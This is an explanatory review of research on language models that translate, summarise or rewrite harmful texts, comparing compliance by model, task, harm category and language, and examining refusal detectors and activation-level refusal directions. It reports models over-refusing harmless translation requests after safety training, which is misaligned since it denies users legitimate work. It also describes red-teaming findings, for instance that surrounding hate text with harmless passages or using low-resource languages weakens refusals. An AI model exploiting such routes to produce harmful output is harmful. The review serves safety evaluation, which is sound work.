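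Safety examples work better when they resemble the task the model is being trained on. Eiras and colleagues had another language model reword existing safety examples in the style of the user's training data, then mixed them into data designed to weaken refusals. In most cases, compliance with harmful instructions stayed below 5 percent when reworded examples made up 1 percent of the mix. With ordinary safety examples, compliance under one of the attacks never fell below 40 percent, even when they made up half the data.

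Training on safety data may make a model refuse ordinary work. Bianchi and colleagues had already found that too much of it makes models reject harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Jan and colleagues found that adding the new data lowered the share of harmless translation requests answered from 97.6 to 96.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini, from 96 to 95 percent for Llama, and from 95.2 to 82.8 percent for Gemini. They also trained one Llama model on all four tasks with a smaller amount of the safety data. It translated 8 percent of the harmful texts, but it answered only 78 percent of harmless requests drawn from the same source as its translation training.

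That Llama model did better on a second set of harmless translations, answering 93 percent. Those texts came from a French-English collection about food. A fairer test of overcaution would use threatening letters, because a model trained to refuse hateful French is most likely to refuse those.

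## Nine models tested in 2026, by type of harm and model generation

In March 2026, Chu and colleagues published experiments comparing nine ways of processing a harmful text. Translation produced harmful output most often, at an average rate of 51.2 percent across nine models. The models ranged from Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both new at the end of 2025. Each model processed 1,357 texts, whereas Jan and colleagues had 49 translation prompts, so the results can be compared by type of harm and model generation. The newer models were not reliably stricter than the older ones.

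### Nine instructions for each text

CatMacaroni, a small uncensored model, wrote the texts. The researchers kept 50 distinct questions in each of ten categories of harm and had CatMacaroni answer every question five times. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful, and these became the test set. They average about 311 tokens, a fifth the length of the documents Fu and colleagues used in 2023. Two people read 400 of the texts and, after discussing their disagreements, labeled all 400 harmful.

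To check whether text from a small model resembles what people write, Chu and colleagues had uncensored models reword 200 harmful posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board. The new version was still harmful in 184 cases, and the nine models treated originals and rewordings almost identically. This is good evidence that machine-written abuse can stand in for human-written abuse. It is much weaker evidence for instructions, which have to be accurate to be dangerous.

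The models received each text with nine instructions, none of which looks harmful by itself. Translating, polishing or summarizing a text requires almost nothing except the text. Extending it, explaining it with examples or turning it into a story also requires some of the model's own knowledge. The remaining tasks rely mostly on that knowledge. In two of them, the model had to write posts about an invented ethnic group, the VAVA, in the style of the text or on its topic.

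The moderation classifier labeled every reply, and the researchers calculated two rates from its labels. The harmful response rate of a task is

*R = h / t*

where *t* is the number of texts and *h* is the number for which the model's output was harmful. The harmful response number, *N*, counts how many of the nine tasks produced harmful output from a given text. It runs from 0 to 9, and the paper reports its average for each model and each type of harm.

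For translation, *R* is close to a translation compliance rate, but it can be lower because a translation softened enough that the classifier doesn't flag it counts as harmless, just as a refusal does. OpenAI's classifier flagged up to 95.6 percent of one model's replies to the translation task, so the version used in 2026 could evidently detect harm in traditional Chinese, the target language. Jan and colleagues had described the classifier as limited to English, which would have been a serious problem here.

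Chu and colleagues also scored the groundedness of harmful replies, meaning how much of each reply comes from the user's text. Another small model, Mistral 7B, assigned the scores, from 1 (unconnected with the text) to 5 (drawn entirely from it). The table gives the results by task, with Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as an example of a permissive model.

| Task | Harmful response rate, average of nine models | Harmful response rate, Qwen3 | Average groundedness |
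|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | 51.2% | 95.6% | 4.94 |
| Summarize | 40.0% | 74.0% | 4.96 |
| Explain with examples | 35.2% | 77.2% | 4.94 |
| Write a story | 32.5% | 39.9% | 4.75 |
| Polish | 31.9% | 41.6% | 4.94 |
| Extend | 26.8% | 43.3% | 4.84 |
| Suggest ways to spread the content | 14.5% | 20.1% | 4.65 |
| Write posts in the same style | 9.5% | 2.1% | 3.02 |
| Write posts on the same topic | 7.1% | 0.4% | 3.19 |

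A groundedness of 4.94 means that the models added almost nothing when they translated, so any harmful content in the Chinese version was already in the English one.

### Differences between the models

On average, the nine models produced harmful translations of 51.2 percent of the texts, but the rate varied widely. It was 95.6 percent for Qwen3, 79.6 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures imply an average of about 37 percent for the other six models.

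The paper's text gives GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest harmful response number, which contradicts its table of results. The table is right about Qwen3, because that model's nine rates add up to 3.942, the harmful response number the paper reports for it. The researchers probably wrote the sentence about GPT-3.5 Turbo before adding the newest models, since one caption still refers to six models above a list of nine.

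Readers can check the other models' figures with the same calculation. Every model performed all nine tasks on every text, so its average harmful response number should be nine times its average task rate.

| Model | Harmful outputs per text (*N*) | Nine times the average task rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 | 4.032 |
| Qwen3 | 3.942 | 3.942 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.868 | 3.888 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.498 | 3.501 |
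| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 | 1.953 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.061 | 1.062 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.680 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.387 |

The two figures agree to within rounding for five models. They differ slightly for Vicuna and GPT-4 Turbo and more for Llama 2, while for Llama 3 one figure is more than twice the other. The error seems to be in the average task rates, because weighting Llama 3's results for the ten types of harm by the number of texts in each gives 0.178 again, and the nine-model averages for the separate tasks add up to a total that fits the first column.

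Llama 3 is the strictest model on either figure, so its rank is the same. Translation is one of the nine tasks that make up the correct figure of 0.178, and three others account for 0.022 of it, so Llama 3's harmful response rate for translation was at most about 16 percent. The same subtraction for Llama 2 gives a maximum of about 41 percent.

Capability does not explain these differences well. Chu and colleagues suggest a trade-off between safety and usefulness because three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo rank in the same order on a public leaderboard of chatbot quality as they do on harmful output. With only three versions, the orders would match by chance one time in six. The larger comparisons are evidence against a trade-off. GPT-4 Turbo was a much better model than GPT-3.5 Turbo and produced less than half as much harmful output. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2's base model, yet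 it produced more than five times as much harmful output as Meta's own chat version. What developers did after the initial training appears to matter more than the model's capability.

### Types of harm

The next table gives the harmful response number for each category, over all nine tasks, with four of the models shown separately.

| Type of text | Number of texts | Average of nine models | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
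|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 93 | 4.81 | 1.56 | 3.61 | 6.42 | 7.19 |
| Sexual | 220 | 3.52 | 0.11 | 3.70 | 2.84 | 5.09 |
| Violence | 108 | 3.35 | 0.15 | 1.62 | 7.25 | 6.03 |
| Intent to self-harm | 136 | 2.98 | 0.21 | 3.03 | 2.85 | 5.21 |
| Threatening harassment | 46 | 2.03 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 4.57 | 4.17 |
| Self-harm, general | 219 | 2.02 | 0.06 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| Self-harm instructions | 225 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 2.94 | 0.61 |
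| Harassment | 53 | 1.76 | 0.08 | 1.11 | 3.08 | 3.96 |
| Threatening hate | 163 | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 2.29 | 2.66 |
| Hate | 94 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.88 |

The models produced more than five times as much harmful output for graphic violence as for hate. Chu and colleagues found that graphic violence combined with translation and similar tasks was especially risky in all nine models.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the texts are. OpenAI's definition of violent content covers anything that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and the graphic category adds only that the depiction is detailed. A war novel or a witness statement would qualify. Chu and colleagues say that a model could not be too strict with their texts, because they are severe violations with no educational purpose. But a model that has learned to translate thrillers may be applying the same reasonable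 rule to these texts. Translation may also be reasonable for the 136 texts in which someone states an intention to harm themselves. A relative or a crisis worker may urgently need to understand such a message, and Gemini's high score in that category would be useful to them.

These arguments do not apply to self-harm instructions, the only category made up largely of hazardous instructions (though OpenAI's definition includes encouragement as well as advice on methods). On average, the category ranks in the lower half of the table, but results vary widely between models. Llama 3 produced about three outputs that the classifier flagged as harmful in more than 2,000 attempts to translate the 225 texts, while Vicuna averaged 4.88 per text. Gemini was more permissive than GPT-5.2 overall but produced far fewer harmful outputs for these instructions, 0.61 per text against 2.94. Its rate for graphic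 violence was nearly 12 times as high. Developers can evidently make a model less likely to process dangerous instructions than other unpleasant text, and an overall compliance rate would not show this difference.

Hate looks like the best-protected category, perhaps partly because the classifier missed harmful outputs. In a later experiment with the same 94 hate texts, human judges, rather than the classifier, labeled all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's translations harmful. In the main results, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged only 1.32 harmful outputs per hate text across all nine tasks. If the classifier had flagged all 94 translations, the other eight tasks would account for just 0.32, compared with an average of 3.24 for those tasks across all types of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo would then have been ten times stricter about hate than about harm in general on those eight tasks, so it seems more likely that the classifier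 missed many hateful translations. CatMacaroni's hate texts may also have been milder to begin with, in which case a small change in wording could take them below the classifier's threshold.

### Newer and older models

OpenAI's models became stricter and then more permissive. GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) averaged 4.04 harmful outputs per text. The average fell to 1.91 for GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), then rose to 3.20 for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Meta's models became stricter, with the average falling from 0.68 for Llama 2 to 0.18 for Llama 3.

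Minor updates also changed the results. Two later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.58 and 3.98, and an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.70. These shifts are much smaller than the gap of 1.29 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, so the rise is probably more than ordinary variation between releases.

More than 60 percent of the net increase in harmful output from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 came from two categories that hold a quarter of the texts. The figure rose from 1.62 to 7.25 for violence and from 0.82 to 2.94 for self-harm instructions. GPT-5.2 produced less harmful output than GPT-4 Turbo from sexual texts and about the same from the other two self-harm categories. OpenAI may have decided that its models should handle violent material more freely, which an experiment that counts every depiction of violence as harmful would record as a decline in safety. The increase for self-harm instructions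 is harder to explain as a deliberate choice.

These totals cover all nine tasks, but a separate set of translation-only tests, judged by people, suggests that harmful translation probably increased too. In these tests, Chu and colleagues placed outside filters in front of the models and found that the filters caught less when harmful text was mixed with harmless text. Every model received the same mixed texts through the same filters, so differences between models must come from the models themselves. With the filter that let the most through, GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful translations of 69.1 percent of the 94 hate texts, and GPT-5.2 did so for 95.7 percent.

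In this comparison, Llama 3 produced harmful translations of half the texts, whereas Llama 2 did so for only 8.5 percent. Llama 3 was also more permissive in a test without outside filters, in which the researchers placed one shortened hate text among four harmless passages. The rates varied with the hate text's position, reaching 80 percent for Llama 3 and 51.1 percent for Llama 2. Llama 3 was stricter when a harmful text arrived alone, but its refusals were easier to disrupt. People who want a web page translated often paste the whole page, including the harmless parts, so this weakness could appear without any attempt to deceive the model.

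### Asking the model to check the text first

A model might translate hateful text because it doesn't recognize the hate, or because it recognizes the hate and translates it anyway. Chu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They tested the six older models in their set on the 94 hate texts. One prompt only told the model to complete the task, another to skip any safety check, and a third to check first whether the text broke the rules and then work step by step.

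Checking first cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations from 100 percent to 27.7 percent (26 of the 94 texts) and the other five models' rates to below 5 percent. The researchers conclude that these models, which they call "unwitting accomplices", can tell harmful text from harmless text but do not always use that ability.

The researchers also compared what each model said about a text with what it then did. In at least 93.5 percent of cases, the model refused texts it had called harmful and processed those it had called acceptable. GPT-3.5 Turbo can therefore have acted against its own judgment on no more than six texts, so it must have wrongly judged at least 20 of the 26 texts it still translated to be acceptable.

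Telling the models to skip the check changed little, except in GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 23.4 points. GPT-4 Turbo had apparently been checking some texts without being asked. The Llamas refused regardless of the prompt, and the remaining models did not check by default.

This fits the researchers' account of the cause, which rests on their finding no translation cases among 500 samples of preference data. The extra sentence supplies a step that safety training may have left out. But asking whether a text breaks the rules also implies that the model is expected to enforce them, which may make it stricter about everything. The experiment included no harmless texts and no legitimate reasons for wanting a translation, so it is unknown whether the extra check would make models refuse acceptable requests. The experiment also left out GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3, the models for which a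 simple remedy would be most useful.

Another experiment helps explain why translation is at the top of the list. The researchers asked models for posts about the invented VAVA people, based on the same hate texts. In one version of the request, the model could use only the supplied text, and in the other it could add its own knowledge. Restricting GPT-4 Turbo to the supplied text raised its rate of harmful output by 31.9 points. The rate rose by 23.4 points for Vicuna, 12.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.5 for Gemma. The two Llamas produced nothing harmful in either version.

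Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than they filter what a user provides. A simpler possibility is that models allowed to add material add harmless material, which makes the result milder. Under either explanation, a task is riskier when the model can add less of its own, and translation lets it add almost nothing.

### Whether the ranking of tasks has reversed

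In the 2023 experiments by Fu and colleagues, Llama 2 complied less often with translation requests than with requests for almost any other task, whereas in the 2026 study translation ranked first for compliance. Both studies had the chat version of Llama 2 7B translate English into Chinese, and Meta's published model did not change between them. If Llama 2 behaved differently the second time, the difference must come from the texts, the wording of the instructions or how the researchers counted compliance.

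Much of the apparent reversal comes from the choice of models. Fu and colleagues left out Vicuna and two other models because those models processed nearly everything. Chu and colleagues included Vicuna and several other permissive models. Three of their nine models (Qwen3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 3 Pro) account for about half of the average for translation, so that average is weak evidence about Llama 2.

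The counting method also affects the ranking. Fu and colleagues counted replies that contained no refusal phrase, so a model that never refused would have scored 100 percent on every task. With a classifier of harmful content, the same model would score higher on tasks that preserve more of the harm. Qwen3's results fit this pattern. It was willing to translate nearly all of the texts, so it is unlikely to have refused to polish more than half of them. It probably polished many into text that the classifier labelled harmless, since tidying an insult can remove it. Summaries also lose detail that a good translation keeps, so translation has an advantage in the 2026 ranking that is unrelated to refusals.

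The Llama 2 results from 2023 and 2026 are consistent where they can be compared directly. In 2026 the model produced no harmful output from the 94 hate texts, in translation or any other task. In 2023 it had translated 2.3 percent of the most toxic documents. Fu and colleagues found more compliance with longer texts, and Llama 2's rate in 2026 likewise rose by up to 7.8 points when the researchers lengthened a text by repeating it. These comparisons cover harmful text presented on its own. Llama 2 translated far more of the hate texts, up to 51.1 percent, when the researchers surrounded them with harmless passages.

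For violent texts, by contrast, Llama 2 averaged 3.26 harmful outputs per text in the graphic category, and translation was among the riskiest tasks in every model. The order of tasks may really have changed for Llama 2 on these texts, but it is impossible to be sure because the two studies counted differently. Fu's documents were mostly about crimes such as fraud and bomb making, and neither study tested the other's texts.

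The 2026 results are easier to interpret for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 both produced harmful translations of well over half the texts, and their compliance rates would be even higher if the classifier missed any softened translations. By the end of 2025, models from several leading developers would have translated a harmful document more often than not.

### Weapons, direct requests and later models

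None of the ten categories covers weapons, so Chu and colleagues did not systematically test texts like the nuclear bomb guide they use to illustrate the problem. Gemini treated self-harm instructions and graphic violence very differently, so the overall average may not predict the rate for weapons. Models may well be stricter about such weapons, because developers put particular effort into preventing help with them. The researchers also left out Anthropic's Claude models, so the results cover only some of the leading developers.

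Even a test of weapons documents would need care in judging what counts as harm. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers multilingual tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says that the same output can pose little risk in one place and be dangerous in another, depending on local rules, infrastructure and the people who might use it. For example, a translated guide may name materials that are easy to buy in one country but tightly controlled in another. A classifier given only the text would label the original and the translation the same way.

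The experiments also don't yield a compliance gap. The researchers had 500 harmful questions but put them only to CatMacaroni, so there is no direct-request rate to subtract. The nearest substitute is the task of writing new posts on a text's topic, which had an average harmful response rate of 7.1 percent. That is 44 percentage points below the rate for translation, and for Qwen3 the difference is 95 points. These figures suggest a wide gap but probably exaggerate it. The user still supplies a text in that task, and the instruction to write about an invented ethnic group makes little sense when the text is about self-harm, so a model could comply fully and produce something strange but harmless.

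*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, from October 2026, provides some indirect evidence about a later model. For this paper, two small OpenAI models translated harmful requests into six languages. GPT-5.4-mini, which is newer than any of the nine models compared, translated into Lao and Haitian Creole, and GPT-5.1-mini translated into the other four. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked 296 translations into each of the four lower-resource languages. Harmful intent survived in 93.6 percent of the translations into one of these languages and in 97.6 to 100 percent of those into the others.

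No more than about 6 percent of the audited translations in any of these languages can have been refusals, because a refusal would not have preserved the intent. The refusal rate at the first attempt could have been higher if the researchers repeated failed requests before the audit. Even so, the result contrasts with that of Hawkins and colleagues, who turned to Google Translate because language models refused to translate so many of their harmful requests. Both studies used short requests. A model could reasonably treat these more leniently than a complete set of instructions, since a translated request for a bomb recipe contains no recipe.

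## Llama 3.1 8B, the languages it refuses to translate from and what happens inside it

Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refuses to translate abusive posts, even when its developer, Meta, wants them translated. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities used the model to translate posts and comments from 17 languages into English so that an English classifier could check them for abuse. Refusals were a problem because the classifier could not check posts that the model had not translated.

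The experiments of Fu, Jan, Chu and their colleagues each covered essentially one language pair, so they could not show whether a model refuses more often in some languages than in others. Meta's results suggest it does. They also show how easily researchers can mistake an inability to translate for a refusal.

### Translating posts for an English classifier

Many languages lack the labeled examples needed to train a good classifier of abusive text, so the Meta researchers tried translating each post into English first. They tested four translators: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and NLLB, a dedicated translation engine from Meta. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best available classifier that had not been trained on the same kind of post. The researchers report refusal rates only for Llama.

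A refusal can do more harm in such a system than an obvious error. The classifier scores whatever English text it receives, and an apology for not translating contains no insults. If the refusal goes undetected, the classifier may well pass the original post as harmless.

To count refusals, the researchers used Nous Research's *Minos v1*, a small classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is a refusal. The refusal rate is

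*R = f / n*

where *n* is the number of posts in a dataset and *f* is the number of replies with a refusal probability above 0.95. The researchers chose this high threshold to limit false alarms, which means that the detector may miss hedged refusals.

The datasets contain harmless posts as well as abusive ones, so *R* is not simply 100 percent minus the translation compliance rate. A model that refuses half of all abusive posts and no harmless ones will have a refusal rate of 10 percent on a dataset in which a fifth of the posts are abusive, and 25 percent on one in which half are.

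Llama's refusal rates differed so much between languages that the researchers plotted them on three separate scales. They also report that refusals were rarer in languages with more text online, measured by the number of documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages. That number ranges from about 280,000 for Amharic to 605 million for Russian.

### Fewer refusals after translation training

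The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with five passes through the translation examples in TowerBlocks, a public multilingual training set. The refusal rate fell in every language. This agrees with Jan and colleagues, who found that the same model translated nearly every harmful French text after their translation training.

For each of five languages, people then checked up to 5 percent of the replies that the detector had flagged as refusals, with a minimum of ten. They decided whether each reply really was a refusal, then read the fine-tuned model's translation of the same post, which was valid every time.

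The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can eliminate refusals completely in the languages they checked. That is a strong claim for such small samples. If a model translates ten out of ten posts, its refusal rate for similar posts could still be as high as 28 percent. Pooling the five languages gives at least 50 posts and lowers that limit to about 7 percent, but the detector had wrongly flagged some of these posts as refused.

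Translating more posts improved the classifier's detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with a lot of text online. The original Llama 3.1 8B, despite its refusals, was the best translator tested for Amharic and five Indian languages. The fine-tuned version was best only for Hebrew and Turkish. When the model knows a language poorly, removing a refusal may just produce a bad translation.

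### Why the languages are hard to compare

The human check shows how much the detector's accuracy varied. The last column gives the share of sampled "refusals" that people agreed were refusals.

| Source language | Posts in the dataset | Web documents in the language | Real refusals among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,398 | 428 million | 100% |
| Thai | 2,794 | 36 million | 100% |
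| Malayalam | 5,170 | 3.4 million | 75% |
| Ukrainian | 5,000 | 48 million | 70% |
| Levantine Arabic | 5,846 | 58 million (all Arabic) | 40% |

The researchers describe the detector's accuracy for Levantine Arabic as high though not perfect, but more than half of the sampled alarms were false. They also call it perfect for Ukrainian, but their table lists 70 percent. If that figure comes from ten posts, the true value could be anywhere from 40 to 89 percent, so the sample would be too small to show much about the detector's accuracy for Ukrainian even if the text and table agreed.

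Errors of this size can create a false difference between languages or hide a real one. If the detector flagged 5 percent of posts in both German and Levantine Arabic, the sampled accuracy would imply real refusal rates of 5 percent for German and 2 percent for Levantine Arabic. Even this correction is incomplete, because people read only the replies that the detector had flagged, so nobody knows how many refusals it missed in any language.

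The amount of text a language has online does not predict the detector's accuracy. The detector did far worse on Arabic than on Thai, although Arabic has more web documents. One possible reason is that the Arabic dataset is in a regional dialect, which may make up little of the Arabic text online. Another possible reason is that the detector, Minos, is designed to read a question together with its answer, but the formula in the Meta paper gives it only the translation. A correct translation of a post that says "I won't talk to people like you" could then look like a refusal.

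According to Nous Research, Minos applies the same "refusal" label to replies that decline for safety, ethical or capability reasons. If Llama replies that it does not understand Malayalam, Minos should therefore count a refusal, even though the reply gives no safety or ethical reason for declining.

The posts also differ between languages. Each dataset has its own sources and its own definition of abuse, so the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about individual languages. In five Indian languages and Hebrew, even the best system did worse than guessing at ranking abusive posts above harmless ones. All five Indian datasets come from the same collection, so the problem may be its labels. A high refusal rate in one of these languages could reflect the posts, the detector or the model.

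Two of the paper's statements about refusals are also hard to reconcile unless the detector raised many false alarms. The researchers write that refusals were rarer in languages with more text online, and that fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate by more in those languages. If the rate started at 4 percent in German and 20 percent in Malayalam, for example, it could fall by at most 4 points in German. A smaller fall in Malayalam would leave the detector flagging more than 16 percent of the fine-tuned model's outputs in that language, even though people found no refusals in their sample.

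### Unable to translate, or unwilling

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from the company Astroware AI, describes the same confusion in translation out of English rather than into it. To train a classifier that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot, the company had several large language models translate harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages. One model refused in Swahili. A filter that searched for English refusal phrases missed it, so the refusal went into the data as a harmless prompt.

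Astroware replaced the filter with one that compares meanings. Another model converts each output into a long list of numbers, and the filter compares that list with the lists for 16 standard refusals in several languages. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so a threshold of 0.72 separated the two.

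This filter still let through outputs that were neither refusals nor translations. More than 27 percent of one provider's Yoruba output consisted of repetitive loops. Astroware had to add a rule to discard texts that use too few different words or repeat the same pair of words at least four times.

A further check used a language model to judge whether each harmful translation had kept the meaning of the original. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found to be accurate. The company turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so there is no automatic way to detect softened translations into these languages.

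After these corrections, Astroware reports that translators typically refused 5 to 20 percent of harmful prompts in each language, and more in low-resource languages. It sent different groups of languages to different models, so the models may account for part of the variation. A capable model working in a major language may rarely refuse. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o declined to translate only one of 300 harmful requests into Chinese.

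The most detailed breakdown of refusals and failures comes from a different task. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models fetched web pages that assist with something harmful. The researchers made a harmful request in English, translated the page into another language and told the model to answer in that language. As in translation, the harmful material came from outside the model, and the model had to work in a language other than English. The researchers then used a language model to sort the harmless answers by why they were harmless.

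The table shows the result, in percent, for four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, and four commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Models and language | Refused the task | Declined because of the language | Unusable answer | Partly or fully harmful after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Small, Hindi | 30.5 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
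| Small, Swahili | 25.0 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 3.5 |
| Small, Igbo | 8.9 | 19.3 | 69.6 | 2.2 |
| Commercial, Chinese | 76.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Commercial, Hindi | 77.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Commercial, Swahili | 90.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Commercial, Igbo | 81.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Most of the small models' harmless answers in Igbo were useless, and fewer than one in ten were refusals. The commercial models usually refused, so confusing inability with refusal is largely a problem with small models in languages they handle poorly. In a separate test, the small models correctly summarized 99.2 percent of harmful requests in English but only 10 to 48.4 percent in four lower-resource languages.

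No human checked these categories, and some vague answers may be deliberate. Not counting the vague answers as failures lowers the share of Igbo and Swahili answers that failed or cited the language from 79.2 to 62.5 percent.

### Direct requests in the same languages

Llama 3.1 8B's weakness with direct requests in Latvian is part of a wider tendency to comply more often in rarer languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave the model 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. It complied with 1.9 percent in English, 3.5 percent in German, 6.1 percent in Arabic, 10 percent in Thai and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Meta's researchers found the opposite for translation, with more refusals in languages that have less text online.

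A model's poor grasp of a language could raise its measured compliance with direct requests and lower its measured compliance with translation requests. Wang and colleagues translated the replies back into English and used a classifier to label each one as refusal or compliance. A confused reply in Yoruba contains no refusal, so it may well count as compliance. In Meta's test, a reply saying that the model cannot read the language counts as a refusal. In low-resource languages, the gap between the two compliance rates could therefore look much smaller than it is, or even seem to disappear.

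A test with a better-known language supports the same conclusion. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that refuse to rewrite hateful posts in a harmless form. GPT-4o-mini refused 11.78 percent of a set of English posts, but 1.09 percent after the researchers translated them into Chinese. GPT-4o-mini handles Chinese well, so inability should not add many refusals there. The translation may have toned down some of the posts, though, and rewriting a post politely is a different task from translating it faithfully.

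### Refusals inside the model

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations to find out why the model treats a translation differently from a direct request, which counting replies cannot show. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them for every token, and these can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Prompts that the model processes similarly tend to lie close together in this space.

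The researchers used five tasks: translation, judging a text's sentiment, answering questions from a supplied document, decrypting a cipher and rephrasing. They consider all but rephrasing legitimate. Rephrasing can itself be harmful, as when a user wants a call for violence made more persuasive. They call a refusal of a legitimate task an over-refusal, a term that assumes the model should have complied. One of their examples is a request to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home.

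To compare kinds of refusal, they computed directions. A direction is the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts:

*h = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)*

*v = mean(legitimate task, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)*

With two numbers instead of 4,096, if answered prompts averaged (1, 1) and refused prompts averaged (4, 5), the direction would be (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), which points from the average answered prompt to the average refused one. If the model refused translations the same way it refuses harmful requests, *h* and *v* should point in nearly the same direction.

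### Translation requests form their own cluster

Maskey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict which of the five tasks a prompt contained. It was right 80 percent of the time at the first layer and 99 percent by the sixth, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. They point out that this is expected, because every translation prompt has the same opening words. The result shows that information about the task is available early, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

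At layer 12, prompts cluster by task. The translations that the model refused are in the translation cluster, close to the ones it carried out, and do not form a single region with refused harmful requests.

The silhouette score measures how well the model's activations separate into groups by comparing each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping the activations by task gave a score of 0.45. Grouping them by whether the model refused or answered, within the same task, gave at most 0.17, and reached that value only in later layers. The activations therefore reflect the task much more strongly than whether the model will refuse.

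The two directions, *h* and *v*, had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17, an angle of about 66 degrees. This is good evidence that the directions differ. It is poor evidence of a partly shared mechanism, even though two random directions in a space this large would almost always have a similarity close to 0, because *h* and *v* both start from the average of the answered prompts. If the three averages were equally far apart, the similarity would be 0.5 whether or not the refusals had anything in common.

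The similarity between the directions also depends on the prompts. When the researchers extended the work to twelve tasks, it rose to 0.67 in Llama. In Gemma 3 4B it was 0.90, so the directions were nearly the same.

The researchers measured how much the refusal direction varies between tasks by calculating, as a percentage, how well a single direction could represent the directions for all the tasks. The figure would be 100 percent if every task had the same direction.

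| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Only Llama shows a large difference. All three models showed clustering by task, but the evidence that over-refusals have a separate direction for each task comes mainly from Llama. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B differently from how Alibaba trained Qwen and Google trained Gemma, and any of those training differences might explain the result.

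### Translation is again among the most refused tasks

The twelve-task version also gives refusal rates for prompts that the researchers considered harmless, though many contained alarming words. The translation prompts asked for translations into Hindi.

| Task | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into Hindi | 18 of 49 | 36.7% |
| Judge the sentiment | 13 of 47 | 27.7% |
| Pick out keywords | 155 of 645 | 24.0% |
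| Draft a message from the text | 12 of 186 | 6.5% |
| Label each word's part of speech | 3 of 186 | 1.6% |
| Put the words in random order | 1 of 186 | 0.5% |

The order of the top three is uncertain because the translation and sentiment samples are small. The gap between those three and part-of-speech labeling is much larger. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused to label parts of speech, even though that task reproduces every word of the source, just as translation carries over all of its content. In 2023, Llama 2 showed a similar contrast between translating documents and restoring their capital letters.

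The refusal rate may be low because a list of labeled words looks less like a message to someone than a Hindi sentence does. Another possible explanation is that the translation set contained a higher proportion of alarming texts. The texts cannot all have been the same, since the translation sample has 49 prompts and the part-of-speech sample has 186.

### Harmful texts that the model does translate

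The clusters could plausibly explain the compliance gap. If Llama 3.1 8B organizes its activations by task, training it to refuse direct requests may not have the same effect on translations. A request to translate a bomb guide would fall in the translation cluster, where the model has had less training to refuse. This would also explain Jan and colleagues' finding that training on translations could remove the model's refusals to translate while leaving its refusals of direct requests intact.

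However, the experiment does not test this account. Maskey and colleagues compared refused prompts with harmless prompts that the model answered. They did not examine harmful texts that it translated, so their results cannot show whether the model failed to detect the harm in those texts or detected it and translated them anyway. Chu and colleagues found signs of both in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they examined only its replies.

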